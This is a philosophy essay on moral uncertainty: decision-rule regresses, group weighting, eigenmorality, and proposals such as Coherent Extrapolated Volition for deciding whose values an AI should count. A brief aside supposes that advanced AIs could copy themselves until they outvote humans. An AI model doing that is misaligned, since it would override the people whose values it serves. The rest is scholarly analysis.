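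In practice people do stop weighing, and Sepielli explains this by distinguishing conscious from unconscious uncertainty. He wouldn't bet his life on what the strings of a guitar are, but he can play a chord without thinking. With a banjo he is consciously unsure and has to work the chord out. Only conscious uncertainty makes us look for a rule, so the search ends when we no longer feel unsure. But Sepielli doesn't think this makes the decision any better. If a doctor's doubts about giving your child a medicine vanish because "Eye of the Tiger" comes on the hospital radio, the prescription is no safer.

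He concludes that rules for handling doubt delay moral recklessness but don't eliminate it. They are still worth having, because someone who knows of several rules but acts on only one gives no weight to the others, which they think may be right. A body whose members have discussed *k* until they no longer feel unsure may be in the same position as the doctor.

### When the answer settles down

The regress would matter less if further rounds of weighing brought the body closer and closer to one answer. *Metanormative Regress* (Tarsney 2019) discusses Philip Trammell's proof that this happens under certain conditions.

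Suppose you know what an act would be worth in each possible situation and how likely each situation is. A decision rule turns this information into one figure for the act. If you are unsure which rule is correct, you end up with several figures, each with its own probability. You can then apply the rules again to those figures, and again to the results. Trammell's conditions are these:

1. You give some credence to only a finite number of rules.
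2. Each rule is complete, meaning that it gives a figure for every act in every case.
3. Each rule is continuous, meaning that slightly different inputs produce only slightly different results.
4. You accept dominance. If every rule values an act at *x* or more, and at least one values it above *x*, then the act is worth more than *x* to you. The same holds with "less" in place of "more".
5. You accept that the correct rule is the same at every level.

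Every act then has one definite overall value. If the rules disagree about an act, there is a lowest figure and a highest one. Dominance requires every rule at the next level to give a figure strictly between them, so the lowest rises and the highest falls. Continuity ensures that they don't stop some distance apart. (Trammell also proved a version without the third and fifth conditions, but it may need levels beyond all the finite ones.)

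In his example, an act is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and you split your credence equally between two rules. The first values an act at the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The second is more cautious and values the act halfway between that average and the lowest possible value. At the first level, the averaging rule gives 0.5 and the cautious rule gives 0.25. At the next level, these two results become the possible values, so the averaging rule gives 0.375 and the cautious rule gives 0.3125, halfway between 0.375 and 0.25.

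| Level | Averaging rule | Cautious rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.313 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.336 | 0.332 | 0.004 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size each round, and both figures approach 1/3. Trammell compares this act with another that is certain to be worth 1/3. At every finite level, the averaging rule ranks the uncertain act slightly above the certain one, and the cautious rule ranks it slightly below. A short proof shows that the two acts are equally good, but someone who stopped after a few rounds would never discover this.

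The limit of 1/3 gives the cautious rule twice as much influence as the averaging rule, even though the two have equal credence, because the cautious rule lowers the figure again in every round. Equal influence would make the act worth 0.375, the plain average of the first two figures. The limit also depends on the starting credences. With a credence of 90% in the averaging rule, the act would be worth about 0.45.

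R's critics and holders could both use this process to resolve their doubts about how to handle uncertainty and still disagree about whether to exclude R. Suppose the two sides assign the earlier costs of 100 and 10 to opposite errors, but share a credence of 0.30 that R is abhorrent and give Trammell's two rules equal credence. The critics' costs settle at about 53 for including R and 8 for excluding it, so they exclude it. The holders' costs settle at about 5 for including R and 80 for excluding it, so they include it.

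Trammell also assumes that the figures at every level belong to a single scale. William MacAskill had described a case in which repeated weighing never settles. One act has an 18/23 chance of being better by 1 unit, and the other has a 5/23 chance of being better by 4 units. MacAskill applies two rules, one of which uses square roots, and then changes the size of the unit. This produces the same figures with the two acts swapped, and each further round swaps them again.

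Trammell replies that we can't change the unit between rounds. A figure at any level has to mean what the act would be worth to you if you knew the figure was correct. He also rejects the square-root rule because its verdicts depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. His reply is good for one person with one scale, but R's critics and adherents have no common unit to keep fixed.

### Stubborn rules

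Tarsney thinks the result is important but not a general solution, because several rules that philosophers defend don't meet its conditions. One is to act on the moral theory you think most probable and ignore the rest, which isn't a compromise between theories. Many moral theories also rank acts without specifying how much better one is than another, or leave some acts unranked.

Trammell himself discusses the worst-case rule, which values an act at the lowest value it might have. The rule violates dominance because the value it assigns stays at the bottom of the range instead of moving inwards, and he calls such rules stubborn.

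Suppose an act has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth 0, while an alternative is certain to be worth 0.0001. Almost everyone would choose the first act. Suppose also that at every level you have 99% credence in the averaging rule and 1% in the worst-case rule. Under the averaging rule, the first act is worth 0.99 at the first level, 0.99 × 0.99 (about 0.98) at the second, about 0.97 at the third, and so on towards 0. After 917 levels its value is below 0.0001, so the alternative has the higher value. Trammell finds this deeply counterintuitive.

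Something similar can happen with R. Suppose an evaluator is 99% sure that R is *not* abhorrent, and assigns a loss of 100 to wrongful inclusion and 50 to wrongful exclusion. The expected loss is 1 from including R and 49.5 from excluding it, so the evaluator should include it. But if the evaluator gives the worst-case rule 1% credence at every level, the expected losses rise towards 100 and 50, and exclusion has the lower expected loss from the 69th level onwards. In the limit, the probability that R is abhorrent doesn't affect the decision unless it is 0 or 1. The decision depends only on the ratio of the two losses, which is what R's critics and holders disagree about most.

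An evaluator might think it fair to give some credence to the best-case rule as well. Repeated weighing then gives no answer, because one rule keeps the lowest figure in place and the other keeps the highest, so the range never shrinks. Trammell admits that he can't fully rule out stubborn rules, but he takes some comfort from the fact that compromise can spread too. If every so often the evaluator gives credence only to compromising rules at a level, the range can still shrink to a point, even if the evaluator believes in stubborn rules at most of the other levels.

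### Weights of respect

So far, a single evaluator has done all the weighing, but Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner developed a procedure for groups. Each member divides a total weight of 1 among everyone in the group, including themselves, according to how much they respect each person's judgment on the question. Each member then replaces their own figure with the weighted average of everyone's figures. If the members still disagree, they do it again. Lehrer and Wagner argue that they should continue because someone who claims to respect a colleague's judgment but won't move towards it is acting as if it deserved no weight.

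Suppose delegates for three value systems, A, B and R, have to agree on a threshold for excluding R:

| Delegate | Proposed threshold | Weight given to A | Weight given to B | Weight given to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| R | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

In the first round, A's delegate moves to 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.50, which is 0.32. B's moves to 0.43 and R's to 0.83. After ten rounds they are at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.48, and if they continue, all three will end up at about 0.45.

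We can find this figure without going through the rounds. Let *a*, *b* and *r* be the influence that each delegate's original proposal has on the final threshold. A delegate's influence is the sum of the weights the delegates give them, with each weight multiplied by the influence of whoever gives it:

$$a = 0.6a + 0.4b + 0.2r, \quad b = 0.4a + 0.5b, \quad r = 0.1b + 0.8r$$

The three have to add up to 1, so *a* is about 0.45, *b* is 0.36 and *r* is 0.18. Multiplying each by the corresponding proposal and adding the results gives the threshold of 0.45. R's delegate has some influence even though A's delegate gives it no weight, because A's delegate gives weight to B's delegate, who gives a little to R's.

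Small changes in these weights can decide whether R gets its share:

| Change to the weights | Influence of A, B and R | Agreed threshold | Decision at *p* = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.45 | include |
| R's delegate respects only itself | 0, 0, 1 | 0.99 | include |
| B's delegate moves its 0.1 from R to itself | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.35 | exclude |

In the second row, R's delegate never moves, and the weight of 0.1 that B's delegate gives it eventually pulls the other two up to 0.99. A delegate who respects nobody else resembles one of Estlund's insular groups, and in this procedure such a delegate brings the others to its own view if they are even slightly open-minded. R's delegate could exploit this by claiming to respect nobody. The others could protect themselves by giving R's delegate no weight, as in the third row, but then R would have no influence on them. If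 R's delegate claimed to respect nobody and the others gave it no weight, A's and B's delegates would settle on 0.35, R's would stay at 0.99, and the three would never agree.

The threshold therefore depends on whether B's delegate should give R's delegate a tenth of the weight or none. To decide that, B's delegate must judge whether someone who believes in endless punishment can be trusted to say how bad allowing it would be. That is very close to the question the threshold was supposed to help answer. Lehrer and Wagner's model also lets members change their weights from round to round, since a good judge of thresholds may be a poor judge of other people. But the new weights come from the same delegates, who still disagree about R.

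As with the critics' and holders' ratios, the result depends on what the delegates average. The three proposals correspond to *k* values of 0.25, 1 and 99. With the weights in the first table, averaging *k* instead would have given a threshold of 95%, and averaging 1/*k* would have given 31%.

### Aaronson's eigenvectors

Applying the procedure again to the three delegates' influence scores leaves their proportions unchanged. Mathematicians call such a set of scores an eigenvector. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the same idea in *Eigenmorality* to define a moral person as one who cooperates with moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones.

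Aaronson's definition of a moral person as someone who cooperates with moral people looks circular, as does the principle behind Google's original search engine, that a web page is important if important pages link to it. In both cases we can start by giving every person or page the same score. People then raise their scores by cooperating with others, and raise them more by cooperating with people whose scores are already higher. After enough rounds the scores settle, and Aaronson uses them to determine who is moral.

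For a well-connected group, repeated weighing settles on the same scores however much credit each person had at the start, so in that sense it removes the dependence on the starting point. But the scores still depend on the record of who cooperated with whom, and on how we count it.

Aaronson's student Tyler Singer-Clark tested the idea with two scoring systems on computer programs playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or take advantage of each other. "Eigenjesus" scores how nicely one player treats another on a scale from 0 to 1, so a player never loses by being kind, even to wrongdoers. "Eigenmoses" uses a scale from −1 to 1, which rewards players for punishing wrongdoers. A program that always cooperated ranked first under eigenjesus but scored below the median under eigenmoses. A program that never cooperated ranked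 last under both.

R's holders and critics disagree about whether it is good to make wrongdoers suffer, and here the answer depends on whether the scale goes below zero. Aaronson agrees that choosing between such measures is a moral judgment. Rebecca Goldstein makes the same point in *Plato at the Googleplex*, where an imagined Plato puts it to a software engineer who thinks Google has solved the problem of justice.

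Aaronson also describes a society split into groups of 98% and 2%, in which people are kind to their own group and cruel to the other. Both measures rate the majority as almost perfectly good and the minority as almost perfectly evil, although the groups differ only in size. The computer scientist Luca Trevisan pointed out that the method can't distinguish a crime syndicate that people hate for its crimes from an equally large ethnic minority that they hate for being different. Aaronson suggests fixing this by considering who started the hostilities and what they knew about the other side. That might help with R if its holders had attacked somebody. But if they have only announced what they would do with their share, critics who shun them are reacting to their values, and we would have to judge those values to know whether the critics are right.

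Aaronson replies that Google's rankings are useful even though they aren't the ultimate measure of importance. He imagines using a similar network of trust to identify experts and make political decisions. But he accepts that people link to web pages for many reasons besides improving their rankings. If a network of trust existed only to settle political questions, people could choose the result they wanted and then claim to trust whoever supported it. R's delegate did this in the second row of the table.

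### A norm that binds whatever one believes

Tarsney answers the regress by rejecting its assumption that a rule for handling doubt applies only to people who accept it. If that were true, someone with doubts at every level would never be permitted to do anything, which is absurd. He infers that at least one norm must apply to people whatever they believe about it, a view called externalism.

Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson, think that the true moral principles bind us in this way. On this view, the body should exclude R if R is in fact abhorrent and include it if not, whatever its credence in R. There would be no exclusion threshold, but a body that can't tell whether R is abhorrent would have no guidance. Tarsney objects that the view can also require people to act against what they are justifiably certain they have most reason to do.

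He prefers to give this status to the enkratic principle, which requires us to act in line with our beliefs about what we have reason to do. For people who are unsure, he uses a version on which they should choose the option with the highest expected value, weighting each possible reason by its likelihood and strength. This rule factors in our doubts about morality but not our doubts about the rule itself, so the regress stops there.

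Suppose someone has read excellent arguments against maximising expected value and believes them. It seems odd to call them irrational for not maximising it. Tarsney answers that rationality means fitting our choices to our beliefs about what matters, and that acting rationally doesn't matter in itself. He also argues that any account of rationality will apply to people who doubt it, so everyone who has such an account is an externalist to some extent. He admits the drawback that his principle can't guide us through doubts about rationality.

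Tarsney compares the regress to a story by Lewis Carroll, in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but keeps asking Achilles to write down the step from premises to conclusion as another premise, so Achilles can never finish. Many philosophers think the story shows that we have to use some rules of inference without adding them to our premises. Tarsney thinks we have to use the enkratic principle in the same way, although he notes that the tortoise never doubts that the step is valid.

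This is a good defence of comparing expected costs, as the threshold formula does. It also deals with the evaluator who had 1% credence in the worst-case rule. That evaluator should include R, because the expected cost of including it is 1 and the expected cost of excluding it is 49.5. The evaluator should not then ask what the worst-case rule would recommend.

Tarsney's principle doesn't supply *k*, though, and he points out that the regress can return when we compare amounts of value across moral theories. Suppose the body's credence that R is abhorrent is 0.30, and it gives equal credence to the critics' and the holders' figures. The critics put the expected loss from including R at 30 and from excluding it at 7, while the holders put them at 3 and 70. Averaging gives 16.5 for inclusion and 38.5 for exclusion, so R gets its share. But this assumes that the critics' and the holders' units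 are equal. If a critics' unit is worth three times as much, the expected losses become 46.5 and 45.5, and the body excludes R.

One solution, based on MacAskill's work, is to treat this as ordinary moral uncertainty. The body would assign probabilities to different versions of each side's theory, all on one universal scale but some with larger units than others. A body that could do this would get a definite answer. But the critics, unlike the holders, would presumably give most of their credence to versions on which the suffering of R's victims counts for a great deal.

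### Designing an artificial judge

Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, argues that people who design AI systems to make moral decisions face a similar regress. In earlier work, Robinson imagines an "AI Decider", an all-purpose system whose decisions affect people in morally significant ways. People disagree about which decisions it should make and which methods would produce them. Robinson thinks the designers should avoid making arbitrary choices in response to this disagreement. They could adopt a method for handling it, but people will disagree about that method too.

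*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) similarly holds that disagreement should make us unsure both what is right and whether there is a uniquely right thing to do. This makes the problem worse for anyone who hopes to find agreement at a higher level.

According to Robinson, existing answers to the philosophers' regress tell designers to stop at a point that is either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement. She proposes a new strategy that she argues is better.

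Both of her complaints also apply to a body deciding about R. To use Trammell's result, it would have to list every decision rule that its members take seriously, agree on a probability for each and find a reason to leave out the stubborn ones. Tarsney's principle is easier to use, but it applies to an agent with a single set of beliefs. A body whose members disagree would first have to choose whose beliefs to use.

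## How do proposals for sharing the long-term future decide whose values count?

Anyone who plans to act on everybody's values at once must first decide who counts as "everybody". Some writers have proposed such plans for societies in general, and others for an AI powerful enough to shape the whole future. They rarely mention a threshold, but each plan includes a decision about how readily to overrule a person's values, and that decision implies a judgment about how bad it would be to overrule them wrongly.

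### Removing malice before counting

Harsanyi's equal-chance veil gives everyone's satisfaction the same weight, but he didn't count every preference. He held that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for them, but he replaced their actual preferences with the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He then excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even those that would remain after this correction.

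He reasoned that our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy. My goodwill towards one person, however strong, can't oblige me to help him hurt someone else out of spite. A malicious person is still a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality has no claim to be considered.

This is a fair answer to a sadist who asks for help, because he is appealing to other people's goodwill and can hardly object when they extend it to his victim. It works less well against a utilitarian who would count malicious pleasures like any others, as Harsanyi says Smart does. Suppose 1,000 spectators would each gain 1 from watching someone torture a man who would lose 500. Counting all gains and losses favours the torture, but Harsanyi's filter rules it out. If the man would lose 5,000, both methods rule it out. The filter therefore matters only when malicious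 gains are larger than the victim's loss. Goodwill doesn't settle those cases, because someone with goodwill towards everyone present might simply add up the gains and losses, as Harsanyi does when nobody is malicious.

Harsanyi's filter also doesn't follow from his axioms. One of them is that if somebody prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, then A is morally better. Suppose a sadist would enjoy a show in which actors torture puppets, and nobody else minds. Under the axiom, putting on the show is morally better than not, but if the sadist's pleasure doesn't count, there is no reason to put it on. So Harsanyi has to limit the axiom to preferences he has already approved.

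R's holders say they want justice and bear nobody ill will. To apply the filter, an evaluator has to judge their motives, and she may be wrong. In the earlier example of ten parties, R's holder lost 100 if R was excluded, and the other nine lost 45 in total if it was included. The people R would punish were not among the ten. If she counts the holder's loss in proportion to the chance that his motive is honest, exclusion causes the smaller loss once she is more than 55% sure that his motive is malicious. If he cared twice as much, she would have to be about 78% sure. So Harsanyi's filter needs a threshold too, and the holder can raise it by wanting the punishment more.

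Harsanyi knew that his account was incomplete. He mentions the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who thought we have to respect only legitimate interests, but notes that Nelson gave no clear test of legitimacy. He says a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward.

The economist Ng, responding to Harsanyi, proposes a more even-handed filter that ignores people's concern for the welfare of others, whether kind or malicious, except where that concern affects their own welfare. R's holders would then lose no more than philanthropists do. But Ng's method compares people's welfare, so it counts a wrongdoer's agony in full, which R's holders reject.

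### Starting from everyone

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) refuses to filter people at the start. He proposes that a superintelligent AI's first goal should be to predict what all living humans would want if they knew more, had thought for longer, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer. The AI would then act where those predicted wishes agreed, rather than on values its programmers had given it from their own.

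The predictions also exclude some values. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it's because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill and hopes to outgrow. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count killing Steve as part of what Fred wants. People who support R out of a hatred they disapprove of would change their minds in the same way. This approach has the advantage over Harsanyi's list of judging people by their own standards, but it doesn't exclude R when its holders have examined their motives and approve of them.

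In his main argument against a stronger filter, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda members who are building such an AI and are wise enough to fear their own mistakes. If he advised them to leave out the wicked, they would leave out people like him. He would want them to include the whole world, so he applies the same rule to himself. He also wants to give people no reason to fight over the starting point.

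Yudkowsky argues against letting programmers keep compassion in the predictions and take hatred out. Anyone who prefers compassion is already making a human judgment, he says, and the AI should look for that judgment in people in general. He also dislikes giving more weight to the wise and kind, because if the programmers define those traits, they are taking over the world by proxy.

Yudkowsky admits that this could go badly wrong. If only 20% of humanity would care about being good, even after reflection, the other 80% might agree, at no loss to themselves, that people can do whatever they like with their own computing power, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. He guesses that humanity's predicted wishes would include a bill of rights ruling such things out, but he won't write one into the AI at the start, because he thinks that if he listed ten rights he would get at least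 three wrong. He is more afraid of fixing the wrong protections in place than of protecting people too little.

Yudkowsky does suggest a final check by a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who might look at the predicted outcome and accept or reject it, but not change it. This judge could make the same two errors as a body deciding about R. He points out that some of what shocks us about a better future may be an improvement. For example, the interracial marriages of 2000 would have appalled many Americans of 1800.

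The judge's threshold also depends on what happens after a rejection. Suppose the predicted future is good except that it includes R's punishments, which make it worse by 100 units if R is abhorrent and make no difference if it isn't. If a rejection only means trying again, which loses 5 units, the judge should reject the outcome when their credence that R is abhorrent is above 5%. If a rejection means losing the rest of that future, worth 50 units, the threshold is 50%. If the rest is worth more than 100 units, the judge should accept the outcome even when certain that R is abhorrent.

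Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three tries. For the later tries, he suggests starting from an idealised human with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. So if the judge rejected what unfiltered humanity wanted, the second try could include the filter that he kept out of the first.

### What a count cannot settle for itself

Including all living humans is also a choice. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that anyone who designs an AI to follow society's combined values must first settle whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). The designer can't leave these decisions to the AI, because it needs the answers before it can work out what society wants.

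A process can change its membership later, but only if its first members decide to. As Baum notes, women in the United States got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Yudkowsky would similarly let humanity's predicted majority decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

Some arguments favour counting the values of a narrower group. Baum cites Nick Bostrom's worry that large parts of humanity may have evil preferences, in which case counting everyone could produce horrific results. But to exclude antisocial people, a designer has to define them, and Baum points out that ideas of madness and mental illness have changed dramatically over time.

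Others favour a wider group. About a quarter of living people are under 15, and the people who might exist in future could vastly outnumber everyone alive. Baum also considers animals and advanced AIs, though AIs could copy themselves until they outvoted everyone else. Many of the people R would punish may not have been born yet, so someone would have to speak for them. R's holders might nominate a proxy who says that these people would accept their punishment once they understood their crimes.

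People might also try to change the result by changing who belongs to the group whose values are counted. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* mentions fertility policy and genocide as possible means. Baum thinks we would need ethics to tell good attempts at influence from bad ones. A designer who relied on counting people's values to settle ethical questions would then need an ethical view to protect the process from bad influence.

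Measurement can set *k* without anyone noticing. Baum cites a review of 41 studies on how much less people value gains and losses that come later. The discount rates in those studies run from −6%, which makes later events matter more, to infinity, which makes them not matter at all. He thinks much of the variation comes from the way researchers measured people's preferences. For endless punishment the rate makes an enormous difference. Suppose R's punishments do 1 unit of harm a year forever if R is abhorrent, and wrongly excluding R has a one-off cost of 20:

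| Annual discount rate | Total cost of the punishment | *k* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 1 | 50% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.2 | 17% |
| 0% | infinite | 0 | 0% |

A designer who thought he was only choosing a questionnaire could move the threshold from 50% to 17%.

The designer also has to choose between people's present values and the ones they would reach on reflection. Baum isn't sure that reflection improves people's values. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that having children is wrong and that humanity should die out. Reflection might similarly lead some people to give up R and others to adopt it.

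Aggregation is also difficult because some people hold values that they refuse to trade off against anything. R's critics might regard endless torture as infinitely bad, while its holders think the same of letting the worst wrongdoers escape. A designer could combine these views by capping how strong any value may be. If both sides reach the same cap, *k* is 1 and the threshold is 50%, whatever either side thinks the ratio should be.

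One defence of counting everyone is that a crowd makes better decisions than an individual. Baum replies that this needs a standard for "better". If the standard is the crowd's own combined view, the argument is circular, and if it is something else, the designer has already adopted an ethical view. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025; a different Baum) similarly argues that combining people's opinions moves the weighing of moral considerations elsewhere, often to where it is harder to see, rather than replacing it.

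### Choosing a method by its moral risk

Even once it is settled who counts, people will disagree about what is right. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, asks how an AI should decide when the people a decision affects disagree. For simplicity, she assumes that we know who they are and that they all count equally. A compromise solution, which she also calls political, looks for a fair settlement. An epistemic solution treats people's opinions as evidence about what is morally true. She thinks either is easier to justify than having a designer simply pick a moral theory, since people often disagree about the theory itself.

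Some people think a law requiring seatbelts is morally necessary because it saves lives, and others think it is repugnant because it restricts freedom. A compromise might be a small fine for not wearing a seatbelt. An AI using the epistemic approach would instead estimate how likely each side is to be right and how bad it would be to follow the wrong one. If many people held R, they could win concessions under a compromise even if they were almost certainly wrong, while under the epistemic approach their numbers would help them only as far as their opinions were good evidence.

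Robinson argues that designers should choose the approach with the least moral risk, meaning both the chance of going morally wrong and what would be lost. She doesn't think this favours one approach in general. Epistemic solutions look safer, but people also disagree about what counts as good evidence on moral questions.

This is sensible advice, but a designer can't follow it without a figure for how bad each error would be. Suppose a compromise would include R, an epistemic solution would exclude it, and the two would otherwise give the same results. At a credence of 0.30, the epistemic solution is less risky by the critics' earlier figures, and the compromise is less risky by the holders' figures. The body could choose a method before knowing which value systems it will have to judge, so that no single case decides the choice, but it would still need to estimate how bad the typical errors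 would be.

### Does trade avoid the threshold?

People with different values may not need a common method if they can make deals. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. The donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give all $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support, without either having to change their mind about guns. In an early draft of *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) formally models such deals and argues that even pro-life and pro-choice advocates could gain from them.

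R's critics could try something similar, without anyone having to estimate how likely R is to be abhorrent or choose a *k*. Suppose R's holders control 1% of all resources. They value using it for punishment at 10, and would value each 1% they used for worship at 6. The critics value each 1% of resources at 1, and would lose 50 if the punishment went ahead. They offer the holders a second 1% if the holders use both for worship. The holders then get 12 instead of 10, and the critics give up 1 to avoid losing 50.

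The deal is possible only because the holders already had a share. Like Nash's bargaining solution, Ord's account compares each deal with what would happen without it. If the body had excluded R beforehand, the holders would have had nothing to trade and the critics no reason to offer them anything. The holders end up with 2% of all resources if the body lets them in and none if it doesn't. Trade can therefore improve on the body's decision about R only after the body has made it.

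Some holders might also refuse to trade away justice for anything. Forethought points out that trade works best when people want compatible things. A group that wants bliss and a group that wants wisdom could create beings who have both. But two groups that care about worship may have little to offer each other if they worship different gods. R's holders and critics are in a similar position to the worshippers, since they care about the same wrongdoers but want opposite things for them. They can still trade if, as in the example, the holders also want something else.

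A trade, like a bargain over the threshold, could satisfy both sides and still harm the people R would punish. Ord at first judges trades only by the traders' own moral views, and considers possible harm to outsiders separately.

Trade also gives people a reason to make threats. In the example, the critics would have paid up to 50 to prevent the punishment, so someone with no interest in justice might claim to hold R in order to be paid. Forethought imagines that Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not Bob pays, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. People with the correct moral view may also be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to people who make them.

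To prevent extortion by banning threats, the body would have to tell extortioners from sincere holders of R, since both offer to refrain from punishment in return for resources. A ban that was too strict would stop honest people from making a deal that would prevent the punishment, while one that was too lenient would reward extortion. Forethought isn't sure that everyone could agree on a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that such a system would be stable.

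How strict to be depends on how heavily bad outcomes weigh against good ones. Forethought warns that if bad outcomes weigh much more, people who carry out threats with even a small fraction of resources could destroy most of the future's value. R's holders could do the same with a small share. Suppose they spend 1% of resources on punishment, while the other 99% produces 99 units of good. If an evaluator thinks the punishment would cancel out all of that good if R is abhorrent, they would put the loss from wrongly including R at 99 units. If wrongly excluding R would waste a share that could have produced 1 unit of good, *k* is 1/99 and the threshold is 1%.

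Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* also discusses the opposite danger, that a majority might ban the very best things. It compares this to the bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, since someone who cares only about pleasure might think these drugs are the best goods money can buy. People who hold R would say the same about a ban on endless punishment, because they think endless punishment is the most important use anyone could make of a share of the future.
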